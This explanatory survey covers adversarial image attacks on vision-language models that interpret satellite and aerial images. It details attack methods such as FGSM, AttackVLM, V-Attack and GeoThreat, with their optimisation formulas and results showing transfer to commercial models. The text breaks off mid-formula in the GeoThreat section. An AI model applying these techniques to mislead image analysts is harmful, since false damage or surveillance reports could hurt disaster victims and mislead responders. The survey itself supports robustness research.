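# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models that interpret satellite and aerial images

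## Overhead images, vision-language models and adversarial examples

An overhead image is a picture of the ground taken from a satellite, aircraft or drone. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text, and either scores how well the two match or writes an answer. A user can ask such a model in plain words what kind of place a satellite has photographed, or which houses a storm has destroyed. An adversarial attack on a VLM is a deliberate change to the image, meant to make the model give a wrong output. The change can be faint enough for a person to overlook and still lead the model to describe an airport as farmland.

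In many of the proposed uses, a wrong answer would hurt somebody. After a hurricane, responders need to know quickly which buildings are still standing. *VLCE* (2025) proposes a system that writes damage descriptions from satellite and drone images, because general-purpose VLMs tend to report little more than the presence of houses and streets. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani et al., 2026) calls for even finer detail about each building's function and condition, which existing benchmarks barely test. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai et al., 2026), a study of attacks on these models, names urban monitoring and disaster assessment as uses where security is critical.

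Intelligence work is another application. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Expands TensorGlobe With Google Earth AI Integration*, the satellite company Vantor arranged in early 2026 to add Google's Earth AI imagery models, which include VLMs, to its own platform for classified settings without a public cloud connection. The article lists broad-area surveillance among the uses. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports on a Chinese system for automating satellite targeting and surveillance.

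Some of this analysis is also moving into orbit. Satellites usually send down large batches of images for people and software to sift, but *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes a satellite that identified the contents of its images itself. If an onboard model selects which images to send, an analyst may never see the one it misinterpreted.

### From pixels to an answer

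GeoChat is a VLM that answers questions about overhead images. It is a convenient example to follow from end to end because *GeoChat* (Kuckreja, Danish and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of every stage.

If an aerial photograph of an airport is resized to 504 by 504 pixels, the model's first component, the image encoder, cuts it into 1,296 squares (36 rows of 36), each 14 by 14 pixels. At a ground sample distance of half a metre, meaning that each pixel covers half a metre of ground, each square is seven metres across. A car fits inside one square, while an airliner spreads over a few dozen. The encoder then turns each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a patch token.

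The encoder is a transformer, a network in which every layer updates each token with information from the others. By the last layer, the token for a square of bare tarmac can also contain information about the aircraft parked beside it. The encoder also computes a class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image.

A small network called an adapter then converts each of the 1,296 patch tokens from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the length of the vectors that GeoChat's language model uses to represent words. GeoChat does not pass on the class token. The language model, the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, receives the converted tokens together with the user's question. It generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on the image tokens, the question and the text so far. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) describes much the same sequence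 for VLMs that run on satellites.

GeoChat's encoder originally took images of 336 by 336 pixels, which gives only 576 squares. Kuckreja and colleagues increased the resolution because small objects were getting lost. The language model still gets all its information about the airport through the encoder's 1,296 vectors. If an attacker can make them resemble the vectors of a wheat field, the language model has no second view of the scene to check them against.

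### Models that score and models that write

GeoChat's image encoder comes from CLIP, a model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, but it does not generate text. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length, so the dot product of two vectors can measure how well an image and a caption match.

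During training the model receives a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and has to work out which belongs to which. For image *i* the quantity to minimise is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^I \cdot z_i^T/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(z_i^I \cdot z_j^T/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i^I$ is the vector of the image, $z_j^T$ is the vector of caption *j*, and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores separate. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption out of *N*. A symmetric term does the same from captions to images. In vision transformers of this kind, the image vector comes from the class token, so training affects the patch tokens only indirectly.

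To classify an image of an airport with CLIP, a user writes one caption for each possible type of place and takes the caption with the highest score. A CLIP-type model can only rank the captions it is given, so an attack only has to change the ranking. If the model generates text, the attack's effect must also carry through the adapter and the language model and appear in the output.

A remote sensing VLM is a VLM trained or fine-tuned on overhead images. The makers of these models all faced a shortage of captions, because satellite images usually lack the surrounding text that photographs on the web tend to have. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) pooled the field's three main captioned datasets in *RemoteCLIP* and had about 13,000 images. The main models differ largely in how their makers dealt with this shortage.

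- RemoteCLIP (scores): Liu and colleagues continued CLIP's training on 165,745 images with five captions each. Simple rules wrote most of the captions from the labels in object-detection and segmentation datasets.
- GeoRSCLIP (scores): Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *RS5M and GeoRSCLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP on 5 million overhead images. They filtered these out of public image-text collections or had an existing VLM caption them.
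- SkyCLIP (scores): its training set, *SkyScript*, has 2.6 million pairs and uses map coordinates to link each image to entries in OpenStreetMap.
- RS SigLIP2 and RS MaMMUT (score): Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, trained these two Google models on overhead images with captions from Gemini, which drew on Google Maps data, and on web images with text.
- GeoChat (writes): Kuckreja and colleagues fine-tuned a general VLM, LLaVA-1.5, on about 306,000 instructions with answers. Vicuna wrote the dialogues from short text descriptions, without access to the images.
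- LHRS-Bot (writes): *LHRS-Bot* (2024) pairs images from around the world with map data from volunteers, which a language model rewrote as captions.
- TEOChat (writes): Irvin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TEOChat*, fine-tuned a video VLM on 554,071 examples, among them before-and-after views of disaster damage. It accepts up to eight images of one place over time.

The remote sensing VLMs GeoChat and TEOChat use a general-purpose image encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Their developers froze this encoder and trained only the later parts of each model on overhead images.

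Reusing an existing image encoder was a sensible way to save effort. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests of CLIP on RESISC45, a benchmark of 45 types of overhead scene. The largest CLIP model picked the right caption for only 71.7% of the images, but a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors reached 94.9%. So the vectors already held most of the information needed to tell the scenes apart, but CLIP often failed to link them to the right words. The drawback of reuse is that the encoder inside a specialised model may be one that anybody can download and study.

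### What makes an example adversarial

Fu and colleagues define the attack as a search under a constraint:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

The original image is $x$, say the airport, and the target image $x_t$ shows what the attacker wants the model to report, say farmland. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, which has one number for every colour value of every pixel. The encoder is $f_\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two encodings are. The attacker looks for the perturbation that brings the encoding of the altered airport image as close as possible to the encoding of the farmland image, without changing any colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The resulting image, $x+\delta$, is the adversarial example.

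The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values in an ordinary image run from 0 to 255, and Fu and colleagues allow a change of up to 16/255, about 6% of the range. A value of 120 may therefore end up anywhere between 104 and 136. The budget is a rough proxy for what a person would not notice, since a change of 16 levels is easier to see on still water than on woodland. Some attacks have no such budget and instead constrain the altered image to look like an ordinary one with some cloud in it.

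A six per cent change can switch a model's output from airport to field because the attacker chooses the direction of the change to every colour value, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Fu and colleagues used, has 150,528 of them. Random noise of the same size would usually not have this effect. Suppose a feature inside the encoder were a weighted sum of the colour values, with weights $w_i$. Random changes would mostly cancel out, but changes that each follow the sign of their own weight would shift the sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which can be large when there are 150,000 terms. Real encoders are not weighted sums, but over small distances they behave enough like them for the method to work.

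The attacker uses the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value to bring the two encodings closer. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, trims any change beyond the budget, and repeats.

Computing a gradient requires the model's internal parameters. Attacks with access to them are called white-box, and attacks without it, including any on a commercial VLM over the internet, are called black-box. Black-box attackers usually compute the perturbation on a surrogate encoder, a model they can inspect, and then show the altered image to the victim model. If the perturbation also works on the victim, the attack transfers. A perturbation can easily exploit a quirk of one surrogate that the victim does not share, so attackers often compute it on several surrogates at once. Fu and colleagues, for example, used five CLIP encoders.

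One of those five is a ViT-L/14, the same type as the encoders in GeoChat and TEOChat. Fu and colleagues describe their attacks as black-box, which is correct in the sense that they never used the victims' parameters. But CLIP is much more similar to GeoChat than to GPT-5-mini, a commercial model whose encoder is not public, so success on GPT-5-mini is stronger evidence that the attacks transfer.

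The formula above describes a targeted attack, which is meant to produce one particular wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, and the attacker can push the encoding away from that of the original image. An untargeted attack may be enough to hide an airfield, but making an analyst believe in a flood that did not happen takes a targeted one. Both normally require a new calculation for each image. A universal perturbation avoids this because it is a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. This helps someone who can tamper with a stream of images but has no time to work on each one.

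Studies report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images on which the attack meets its stated criterion. The criterion varies, so percentages from different studies often cannot be compared. Fu and colleagues use two criteria. For classification, the model has to output the chosen target class. For captioning, a language model scores the similarity between the victim model's captions for the altered image and the target image, and every score above 0.5 counts equally as a success.

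The model's accuracy without an attack also matters. In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that GeoChat named the right type of scene for only 65.85% of clean images from AID, a standard set of aerial photographs. A study that counted every wrong answer as a success would therefore report an ASR of about 34% on these images without any attack. The caption test of Fu and colleagues avoids this problem, because its success rate on unaltered images was zero for all six models compared.

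## How object details and scene context combine in an overhead image

An aircraft on tarmac is good evidence for an airport, but aircraft also stand in museums and scrapyards, so a model also needs to see the runway, taxiways and terminal in roughly the right arrangement. The aircraft is an object cue, meaning evidence from one part of the image, and the arrangement and surroundings are the scene context. Fu and colleagues, who built the GeoThreat attack, claim that a model has to combine the two more for overhead images than for ordinary photographs, and that this makes it harder for an attacker to get a specific wrong answer from the model.

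### What changes when the camera looks down

People usually hold a camera upright and point it at a subject, so the sky ends up at the top of the photograph and the subject near the middle. Images taken from straight above don't follow this layout, and a satellite image rotated by 90 degrees still looks normal. Aircraft and ships can point in any direction, so many datasets of overhead objects give each box a rotation angle as well as a position and a size. Drone images taken at a slant fall between these two cases.

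Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), who introduced the *AID* dataset of 10,000 aerial images, note that images also vary with time of day and season. Shadows change direction during the day, and the same mountain can be green in one season and white in another.

Overhead images also tend to contain many small objects instead of one large one. *RICapBench* (Wang, Xu and Tan, 2026) labels about 245,000 objects in 27,000 satellite and drone images, or nine per image. About 58% of the objects are small by the usual standard, with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels. *SkySeaLand* (2026), a collection of satellite images of transport, has about 15 aircraft, boats, cars or ships per image.

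A single object is often not enough to identify the kind of place an image shows. A beach and a port both have water and a shore, and a car park and a residential street both have cars. Xia and colleagues deliberately included such pairs in their set of aerial images. A stadium and a playground may both contain a sports field, and differ mainly in whether stands surround it. A park and a resort may both have a lake and some buildings, but the resort's buildings are mostly villas. UC Merced, an older set, has separate classes for dense, medium and sparse housing. These differ mainly in how close together the buildings are, so a model could recognise every house and still pick the wrong class.

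The bag of visual words, an early method of classifying scenes, cut an image into small patches, sorted the patches into types and counted each type. The counts ignored position, so two places with similar amounts of water, concrete and roof could get similar descriptions even if their layouts were very different. Xia and colleagues review later methods that include position.

### The same aircraft at different scales

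In a ground-level photograph, perspective helps show whether a car is small or just far away. In an image taken straight down, every pixel covers about the same width of ground, but that width varies greatly from one image to another, and users often do not tell the model what it is. *All Grains, One Scheme (AGOS)* (2022) gives a range of 0.2 to 30 metres per pixel for a single benchmark, NWPU.

Resizing adds to the problem. UC Merced images are 256 pixels wide, at one foot (0.3 metres) per pixel. AID images are 600 pixels wide, at anything from about half a metre to 8 metres per pixel. Fu and colleagues used both datasets and resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. An AID image at its sharpest covers 300 metres of ground, so after resizing each pixel covers 300/224, or 1.34 metres. An airliner 36 metres long then takes up 36/1.34, or about 27 pixels. The same arithmetic gives the other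 sizes:

| Image | Ground covered | Ground per pixel after resizing | 36 m aircraft | 4.5 m car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 78 m | 0.35 m | 103 pixels | 13 pixels |
| AID, sharpest | 300 m | 1.34 m | 27 pixels | 3 pixels |
| AID, coarsest | 4,800 m | 21 m | under 2 pixels | a fraction of a pixel |

Fu and colleagues computed their attack on CLIP encoders that divide an image into squares 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. In UC Merced the airliner spans more than three of the 32-pixel squares, but in the sharpest AID images it fits inside one. A 14-pixel square in those AID images covers ground nearly 19 metres across, enough for about two dozen parked cars, and the encoder initially represents them all with a single patch token. It may still recognise a car park, but probably by the texture of the rows rather than by individual cars. GeoChat takes larger images, but enlarging a 224-pixel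 image does not restore the lost detail.

The classes also change with scale. UC Merced, whose images are only 78 metres wide, has an "airplane" class where AID has "airport". A close-up of one aircraft or tennis court is fairly similar to a photograph with a main subject, and a model can probably identify the object without much help from the surroundings. So the importance of scene context depends partly on how much ground an image covers.

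### What the models do well and badly

The standard account is that VLMs describe overhead scenes well but locate objects badly. It goes back to *Good at captioning, bad at counting* (Zhang and Wang, 2024), which tested GPT-4V, then one of the strongest models. GPT-4V was good at captioning images and recognising places, but poor at locating and counting objects.

Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Remote Sensing*, tested whether this still held for newer models whose training included object coordinates. They asked the models to mark every aircraft, animal or building in an image. A mark counted as correct if it fell within 30 pixels of the object's centre for aircraft and animals, or 15 pixels for buildings. Scores ranged from 0 to 100 and penalised both misses and false alarms. The best scores were 72 for aircraft in satellite images, 30 for elephants, giraffes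 and zebras seen from a helicopter, and 4 for buildings in satellite images. Llama 3.2, which has no advertised ability to locate objects, scored zero on all three.

The newer models could locate objects only if they were large and distinct. Even the score of 72 for aircraft was modest by the standards of specialised software, since a conventional object detector surpassed it after training on between 8 and 16 images. The models mostly failed by missing objects, especially those that were small, partly hidden or close together. They also seemed to stop after marking a certain number of objects.

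Hannan and colleagues then made the aircraft images coarser in steps, from 0.4 to 1.1 metres per pixel. When they kept the image tiles at a fixed size in pixels, each tile covered more ground as the images got coarser, and the model's scores generally fell. When they shrank the tiles to keep the ground area constant, the scores stayed roughly level. This suggests that the extra surroundings caused much of the drop. However, the permitted error stayed at 30 pixels throughout, which is 12 metres on the ground at the sharpest setting and 33 metres at the coarsest. The task therefore became more lenient as the images got coarser, which may partly explain why the scores stayed level.

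*GeoScope* (2026) reports a similar result for counting. The model Qwen3-VL-8B stayed within 15% of the true count in drone images with up to 40 objects. When the images were reduced threefold in size, it undercounted throughout, and by more than 20% when there were more than 20 objects.

*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from GeoThreat's, made a broader comparison, testing 19 VLMs, all from 2025 or earlier, on 28 kinds of task. GPT-4o picked the right type of land cover for 89% of images, but it succeeded in under 4% of cases when it had to draw a box around one object among several, based on a written description. Other models had a much smaller gap. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81% on land cover and 56% on box-drawing. Outlining objects pixel by pixel was hard for every model, with most scores below 15%.

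In the most recent of these tests, from November 2026, Wang and colleagues had each model find the objects in an image without being told what to look for, then describe each one and its position relative to its neighbours. Most of the 15 models scored below 25% on finding the objects. The exception was LocateAnything, a model built for the purpose, which scored 44.5%. GeoChat scored 3.3%, even after training on the benchmark's own examples. All the models did worst on images crowded with small objects.

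GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash also scored low, at 6.6% and 17.5%, but they are not their makers' strongest models and did not get the extra training that most of the others had.

Wang and colleagues also report that LocateAnything described spatial relations less accurately than the other models with extra training, but that score covers only the objects each model found. A model that finds few objects may well find the easy ones, so the result may not show that finding objects and placing them in context are separate skills. LocateAnything comes first when the relations of all the objects in the images are counted, with 14% against 10% for the next best model. By this measure, a model that misses objects also misses most of the context they form.

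None of this shows what evidence a model uses when it names a scene correctly. It might recognise the layout, the texture or one telltale object, and in some cases it may hardly use the image at all. When Fu, Liu and colleagues asked their questions without the images, most of the remote sensing VLMs scored nearly as well on the tasks compared, presumably because they relied on the wording of the questions and answer options. On questions about how objects are positioned relative to each other, GeoChat scored 15%, below what random guessing among six options would give. If an answer never depended on the image, an attacker cannot change it by changing the image, and the model will look robust only because it ignored the image.

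### Context matters in photographs too

To find out what a model relies on, a researcher has to change the object and the surroundings separately. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary photographs, using image-generation software to replace one object in each scene with another that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly. For example, they might replace a laptop on an office desk with a large piece of ham. They then asked six VLMs, each with at most 7 billion parameters, to name the object in that spot.

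The models were right about 80% of the time when the original object was left in place or the software replaced it with another of the same kind. They were right about half the time when the replacement was a different kind of object that suited the scene, and about 40% of the time when it suited the scene less well or not at all. Most of the drop, then, came from changing the kind of object, and the poorer fit lowered accuracy by only about ten more percentage points.

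The effect of context was clearer when Merlo and colleagues added visual noise. When heavy noise covered an object that belonged in the scene, the models did better with clear surroundings than with noisy ones, apparently because they guessed the object from the room. When the object was out of place, the surroundings distracted the models, and they did better as more noise covered the surroundings. Moderate noise over the surroundings helped even with objects that belonged, as long as the object itself was clear.

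The software may have left traces that affected the results. But one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, also relied on the scene when noise hid the object in a separate set of unedited photographs.

VLMs combine objects and context in ordinary photographs too, so overhead images may differ from them in degree rather than in kind. In the photographs tested, context helped most when the object was hard to make out. Many objects in overhead images are hard to make out because they are so small. A car may be only three pixels long. If VLMs process overhead images the way they process photographs, they should rely on the surroundings more often in overhead images. This extrapolates from household scenes and small models, but it fits the scale figures above.

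Object cues and context also mix inside the image encoder. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the patch tokens of a CLIP encoder in *V-Attack*, which presents a method for changing a single object in a VLM's description of a photograph. The token for one patch drew on regions all over the image, including unrelated ones. A few very active channels dominated the patch tokens, and the same channels stood out in the class token. An attack on patch tokens is therefore never purely local, even in photographs.

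Nie and colleagues also left pure scene images out of their main test set of 300 photographs because these have no clear main object. (They added 1,000 randomly chosen photographs from another collection.) Excluding scenes makes sense for an attack that turns a dog into a cat, but it also removes images like a forest, a desert or farmland seen from above. If V-Attack does worse on overhead images than on their photographs, the cause could be the view from above or the lack of a main object.

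### The claim as a set of predictions

Fu and colleagues base their attack, GeoThreat, on a 2019 review article's contrast between overhead images and photographs. GeoThreat changes an image so that the encoder's summary of it and selected patch tokens both move towards those of a target image. Their reasoning leads to three predictions.

An attack that matches only the whole-image summary, the class token, should be weak. If the attacker wants a residential street to pass for a car park, the class token may end up close to that of a car park while some patch tokens still carry traces of roofs and gardens, and the model may rely on those. The attack could also be weak because GeoChat's language model never receives the class token, so an attack aimed only at that token affects the answer indirectly, whatever the image shows.

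An attack that matches only local details should also be weak. The street already has cars in it. Making some squares look more like parked cars does little if the rest of the image still looks like houses along a road, because the same cars mean something different in that setting.

Attacks should also transfer less well between models. If models differ in how much they rely on object details and scene context, a perturbation optimized against the surrogate encoders may be less effective against the victim. This should matter least when the surrogate and victim are closely related, as CLIP and GeoChat are.

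All of these predictions are about how overhead images differ from photographs. VLMs use both object details and scene context in photographs too, so an attack that targets both might well work better than one that targets either alone on any image. To support the claim, the same attack on the same models would have to show a larger advantage, and a greater loss in transfer, on overhead images than on photographs.

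## How an attack steers a model towards a chosen wrong description

Attacks on overhead images are older than the VLMs that now interpret them. The early ones worked against scene classifiers, networks that assign each image one class, such as airport, beach or farmland, from a fixed list. The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) traces the first such attack to *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018), which reported preliminary tests on a satellite image classifier. Those tests altered only image files, not anything on the ground.

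### Across a label boundary

To train a classifier, its developers define a loss $J$ that is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability, and they adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image $x$ to increase the loss:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every colour value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. An iterative version repeats the calculation in smaller steps. If the loss rises far enough, the model assigns the image to a different class.

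*Adversarial Example in Remote Sensing Image Recognition* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that was 99.81% confident that an image showed an airplane and, after an attack, 99.87% confident that it showed a beach. Success rates depended heavily on the network. On UC Merced, FGSM fooled ResNet50 on 86% of the images and InceptionV1 on none. The researchers counted a success only if the network was more than 70% confident both before and after the attack, so InceptionV1 may have made less confident errors that they didn't count. *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, covered eight networks, six datasets and four attack algorithms. The attacks fooled the networks more than 98% of the time in all 48 combinations of network and dataset.

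Chen and colleagues found that the network assigned most attacked images of a given class to a few other classes that it already represented similarly, and beach was an especially common result. In the follow-up, the errors fell into the same few classes whichever network or algorithm the researchers used. So an attacker who pushes an image out of the airport class can expect a wrong label but has little control over which one. Xu, Du and Zhang (2021) also ran targeted attacks in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They found that networks gave most of their wrong labels with very high confidence.

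These attacks are much harder if the attacker cannot inspect the victim network. Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, looked for weaknesses that different networks share. They reasoned that different networks compute similar features in their early layers, even when their later layers differ a lot. Their attack therefore moves an image's early-layer features towards those of a composite, made either by averaging ten images from different classes (Mixup-Attack) or by stacking strips cut from them (Mixcut-Attack). A small extra term raises the ordinary classification loss. The composite belongs to no single class, so an image whose features come to resemble the composite's also moves away from its own class.

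Xu and Ghamisi computed perturbations for AID images on AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow network, and tested them on the much larger RegNetX-16GF. The iterative version of FGSM succeeded on 35% of the images and Mixcut-Attack on 74%. Part of the gain came from momentum, which makes each step also follow the direction of earlier steps. In another test on AID, adding momentum raised Mixup-Attack's success rate from 65% to 77%.

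The "universal" in their title means that the images fool many networks. Each image has its own perturbation, so these are not universal perturbations in the usual sense. The attack is also untargeted, but Xu, Bai and colleagues describe an extension by Bai and others that aims for particular classes. The extension transferred less well between networks, and in 2022 Xu, Bai and colleagues still listed the transfer of targeted attacks as an open problem.

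### From a label to a target image

A VLM that writes captions doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, so there is no single decision boundary for an attacker to push the image across. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, point out that an image has many correct descriptions. If an attacker only makes one of them less likely, the model can give another.

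An attacker can pick a false sentence and change the image until a surrogate VLM is likely to write it. Dong and colleagues tried this on 100 photographs with three open VLMs as surrogates, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, got the main object wrong in 10% of them. When they instead ignored the text and moved the image's encoding as far as possible from the original, using three image encoders as surrogates, the figure rose to 22%. The comparison is not quite fair, because moving away from the original in any direction is easier than reaching a chosen sentence. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial and open VLMs having similar image encoders but very different language models.

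Most later attacks work on the encoder, and the targeted ones usually replace the label with a target image. The attacker therefore chooses a picture rather than the wording of the false description, which will be whatever the victim model would have written about that picture, including any mistakes.

**AttackVLM** is the basic version. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, start from a false description $c$, have an image generator $h$ draw it, and maximise the similarity between the encodings of the altered image and the drawing:

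$$\max_{\|x_{adv}-x\|_p \le \epsilon} f(x_{adv})^\top f(h(c))$$

An attacker can also match the image directly to the encoding of the text. On one CLIP encoder, the similarity score between image and text was 0.14 for unrelated photographs and 0.31 for drawings of the description. Altering the photographs to match an image of the description raised their score to 0.30, about the same as a drawing, while altering them to match the text raised it to 0.57. A score so much higher than a drawing's suggests that matching the text exploits a peculiarity of the encoder, which another model may not share. An attacker who can query the target model repeatedly can refine the result by adding small random changes to the image and tracking which ones bring the answers closer to the description.

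SSA-CWA, the method behind Dong and colleagues' attacks on Bard, is mainly a way to make perturbations transfer. SSA, the spectrum simulation attack, varies the image's frequency content at each step so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact version of the image. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* introduces CWA, the common weakness attack, which searches for a perturbation that is close to the best one for each surrogate and still works after small changes. In a test on 20 images, no single surrogate encoder gave more than 5% success against Bard, while all three together gave 20%, though that is only four images. The original attack moved the image's encodings away from the clean image's encodings, so a targeted version has to move them towards those of a target image.

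**M-Attack**, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), takes a random crop of the altered image at each step and moves the crop's encoding towards that of the target image, again over several encoders. Because the crop keeps changing, the attack has to spread traces of the target across the whole image. This could work better for some overhead images than others. A crop of a car park usually still looks like a car park, but a crop of an airport may contain only grass, and the attack would still try to make it resemble an airport. M-Attack also has limited control over details. According to Nie and colleagues, it succeeded in under 10% of cases when it had to change three concepts in a photograph at once.

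**FOA-Attack** also matches local features, but treats the matching as an optimal transport problem, which Fu and colleagues describe as a way to avoid overfitting to the surrogates. Standard optimal transport assigns an amount $T_{ij}$ from each feature *i* of one image to each feature *j* of the other so as to minimise $\sum_{ij} T_{ij} C_{ij}$, where $C_{ij}$ is the difference between the two features. The total amount assigned to or from each feature is fixed in advance, so a single striking feature of the target, such as a bright roof, cannot be the match for the whole altered image.

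**V-Attack** changes one named object in the description and tries to leave the rest alone. It works on value features. In each attention layer of an encoder, every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the layer mixes the values of different tokens using weights determined by the queries and keys. Nie and colleagues take the last layer's values before they are mixed, to avoid the global information in the finished patch tokens. In one photograph, the best match between any patch and the word "dog" scored 0.28 with value features and 0.22 with patch tokens. The values still contain some global information, because earlier layers have already mixed the tokens they come from.

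The attacker supplies a source word $t_s$ and a target word $t_t$, perhaps "aircraft" and "lorry". V-Attack computes the similarity $s_i$ of every value feature to the source word and selects the set $I$ of features that score above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity. It then changes the image to maximise

$$\sum_{i \in I} \big[s_i(t_t) - s_i(t_s)\big]$$

This works better for a photo of a dog on a lawn than for an aerial image of a residential area, because "residential area" describes the whole image rather than any one patch. The midpoint rule would still select some patches, because the best-scoring patch is above the midpoint even when the phrase fits none of them well.

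Fu and colleagues also compared GeoThreat with three other attacks. AdvDiffVLM builds the perturbation into the steps of a diffusion model, AnyAttack generates perturbations with a model pre-trained at large scale, and VEAttack disrupts the encoder's tokens regardless of the VLM's task.

### GeoThreat: matching the scene

Fu and colleagues presented GeoThreat in July 2026. To make a model describe a residential street as a car park, the attacker needs an image of each and five surrogate CLIP encoders. The attack starts from the unaltered street image and repeats the steps below 300 times.

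Each round begins by cutting the current street image into blocks and shuffling them at random. A perturbation that depends on one exact layout will do badly after the shuffle, so the attack favours changes that work in many arrangements. Fu and colleagues give block shuffling as the main reason SSA-CWA did well in their comparison, so it may also explain some of GeoThreat's success.

The shuffled street and the car park then go through each encoder, which returns a class token and a set of patch tokens for both images. GeoThreat's first loss compares the class tokens:

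$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{z}_{cls},\, z^t_{cls}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{z}_{cls}$ is the vector for the altered street image and $z^t_{cls}$ is the vector for the car park image. The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and one when they are at right angles. Reducing the loss moves the encoder's summary of the altered image from a street towards a car park. On its own, this loss would be close to AttackVLM with a target image, so GeoThreat adds a second loss for the patch tokens.

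### Choosing the patches

GeoThreat scores each patch by how useful it is for making the model describe the street as a car park, and matches only the most useful ones.

A common way to score patches is to use the encoder's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the others. Fu and colleagues argue that attention alone picks out the wrong patches, because it shows what the encoder currently relies on to recognise the image, such as the roofs of the street, rather than which patches would respond best to a push towards the target. An attack based on attention could also end up exploiting the way one surrogate recognises images.

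They therefore multiply each attention weight by a gradient. The gradient shows how much the similarity between the two class tokens would rise if that weight were slightly larger. For layer *l*, with $N_h$ attention heads, the calculation is

$$\tilde{R}^{l} = \mathrm{Norm}_{row}\Big(I + \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{h=1}^{N_h} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tilde{A}^{l,h} \odot \nabla^{l,h}\big)\Big), \qquad \nabla^{l,h} = \frac{\partial \cos(\tilde{z}_{cls}, z^t_{cls})}{\partial \tilde{A}^{l,h}}$$

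The matrix $\tilde{A}^{l,h}$ contains the attention weights of one head, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own gradient. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, which removes any connection that would make the street look less like the target. The identity matrix $I$ represents the content that each token keeps as it passes through a layer. The normalisation makes every row add up to one.

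In an invented example, a patch of roof has an attention weight of 0.10 and a gradient of 0.2, while a patch of road has a weight of 0.04 and a gradient of 0.9. Attention alone would rank the roof first. GeoThreat ranks patches by the product of the two values, which is 0.02 for the roof and 0.036 for the road, so it ranks the road first, which makes sense if the target is a car park.

Information from a patch can reach the class token through many routes across the layers. Multiplying all the layers' matrices, $\tilde{R} = \tilde{R}^L \tilde{R}^{L-1} \cdots \tilde{R}^1$, combines these routes. The class token's row of $\tilde{R}$ contains one score for every patch.

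The five encoders produce different scores, and their patch sizes differ. GeoThreat lays out each encoder's scores as a map, enlarges each map to the size of the image and averages the five maps. It then converts the average back to each encoder's grid, so all five encoders select roughly the same parts of the street.

From each grid GeoThreat keeps the best-scoring half, rounding up. With a selection ratio of $\rho = 0.5$, the number kept is $\lceil \rho N \rceil$. The counts follow from the image size of 224 by 224 pixels, and the ground distances are for a UC Merced image, which is 78 metres wide:

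| Encoder | Grid | Patches | Kept | Ground width of one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 25 | 11.1 m |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 98 | 5.6 m |
| ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14, ViT-g/14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 128 | 4.9 m |

GeoThreat's local step selects 128 patches, or half the image, which is a lot if the purpose is to find object cues. In the sharpest AID images, a 36-metre airliner is about 27 pixels long after resizing, so it can touch at most nine of the 14-pixel patches. At least 119 of the selected patches must show something else. The local step therefore works mostly on the surroundings, at least in images that cover this much ground.

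The attack can also change pixels outside the selected patches, because the selection only decides which patch tokens count towards the second loss. Every pixel can affect the class token and, through attention, the selected patch tokens, so the perturbation usually covers the whole image.

### Pairing patches with the target

The selected patches need something to match. The top left corner of the street has no particular reason to resemble the top left corner of the car park, so pairing patches by position would often be arbitrary. GeoThreat instead compares every selected patch with every patch of the target image:

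$$M = \frac{\tilde{Z}_{per}\,(Z^t_{patch})^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

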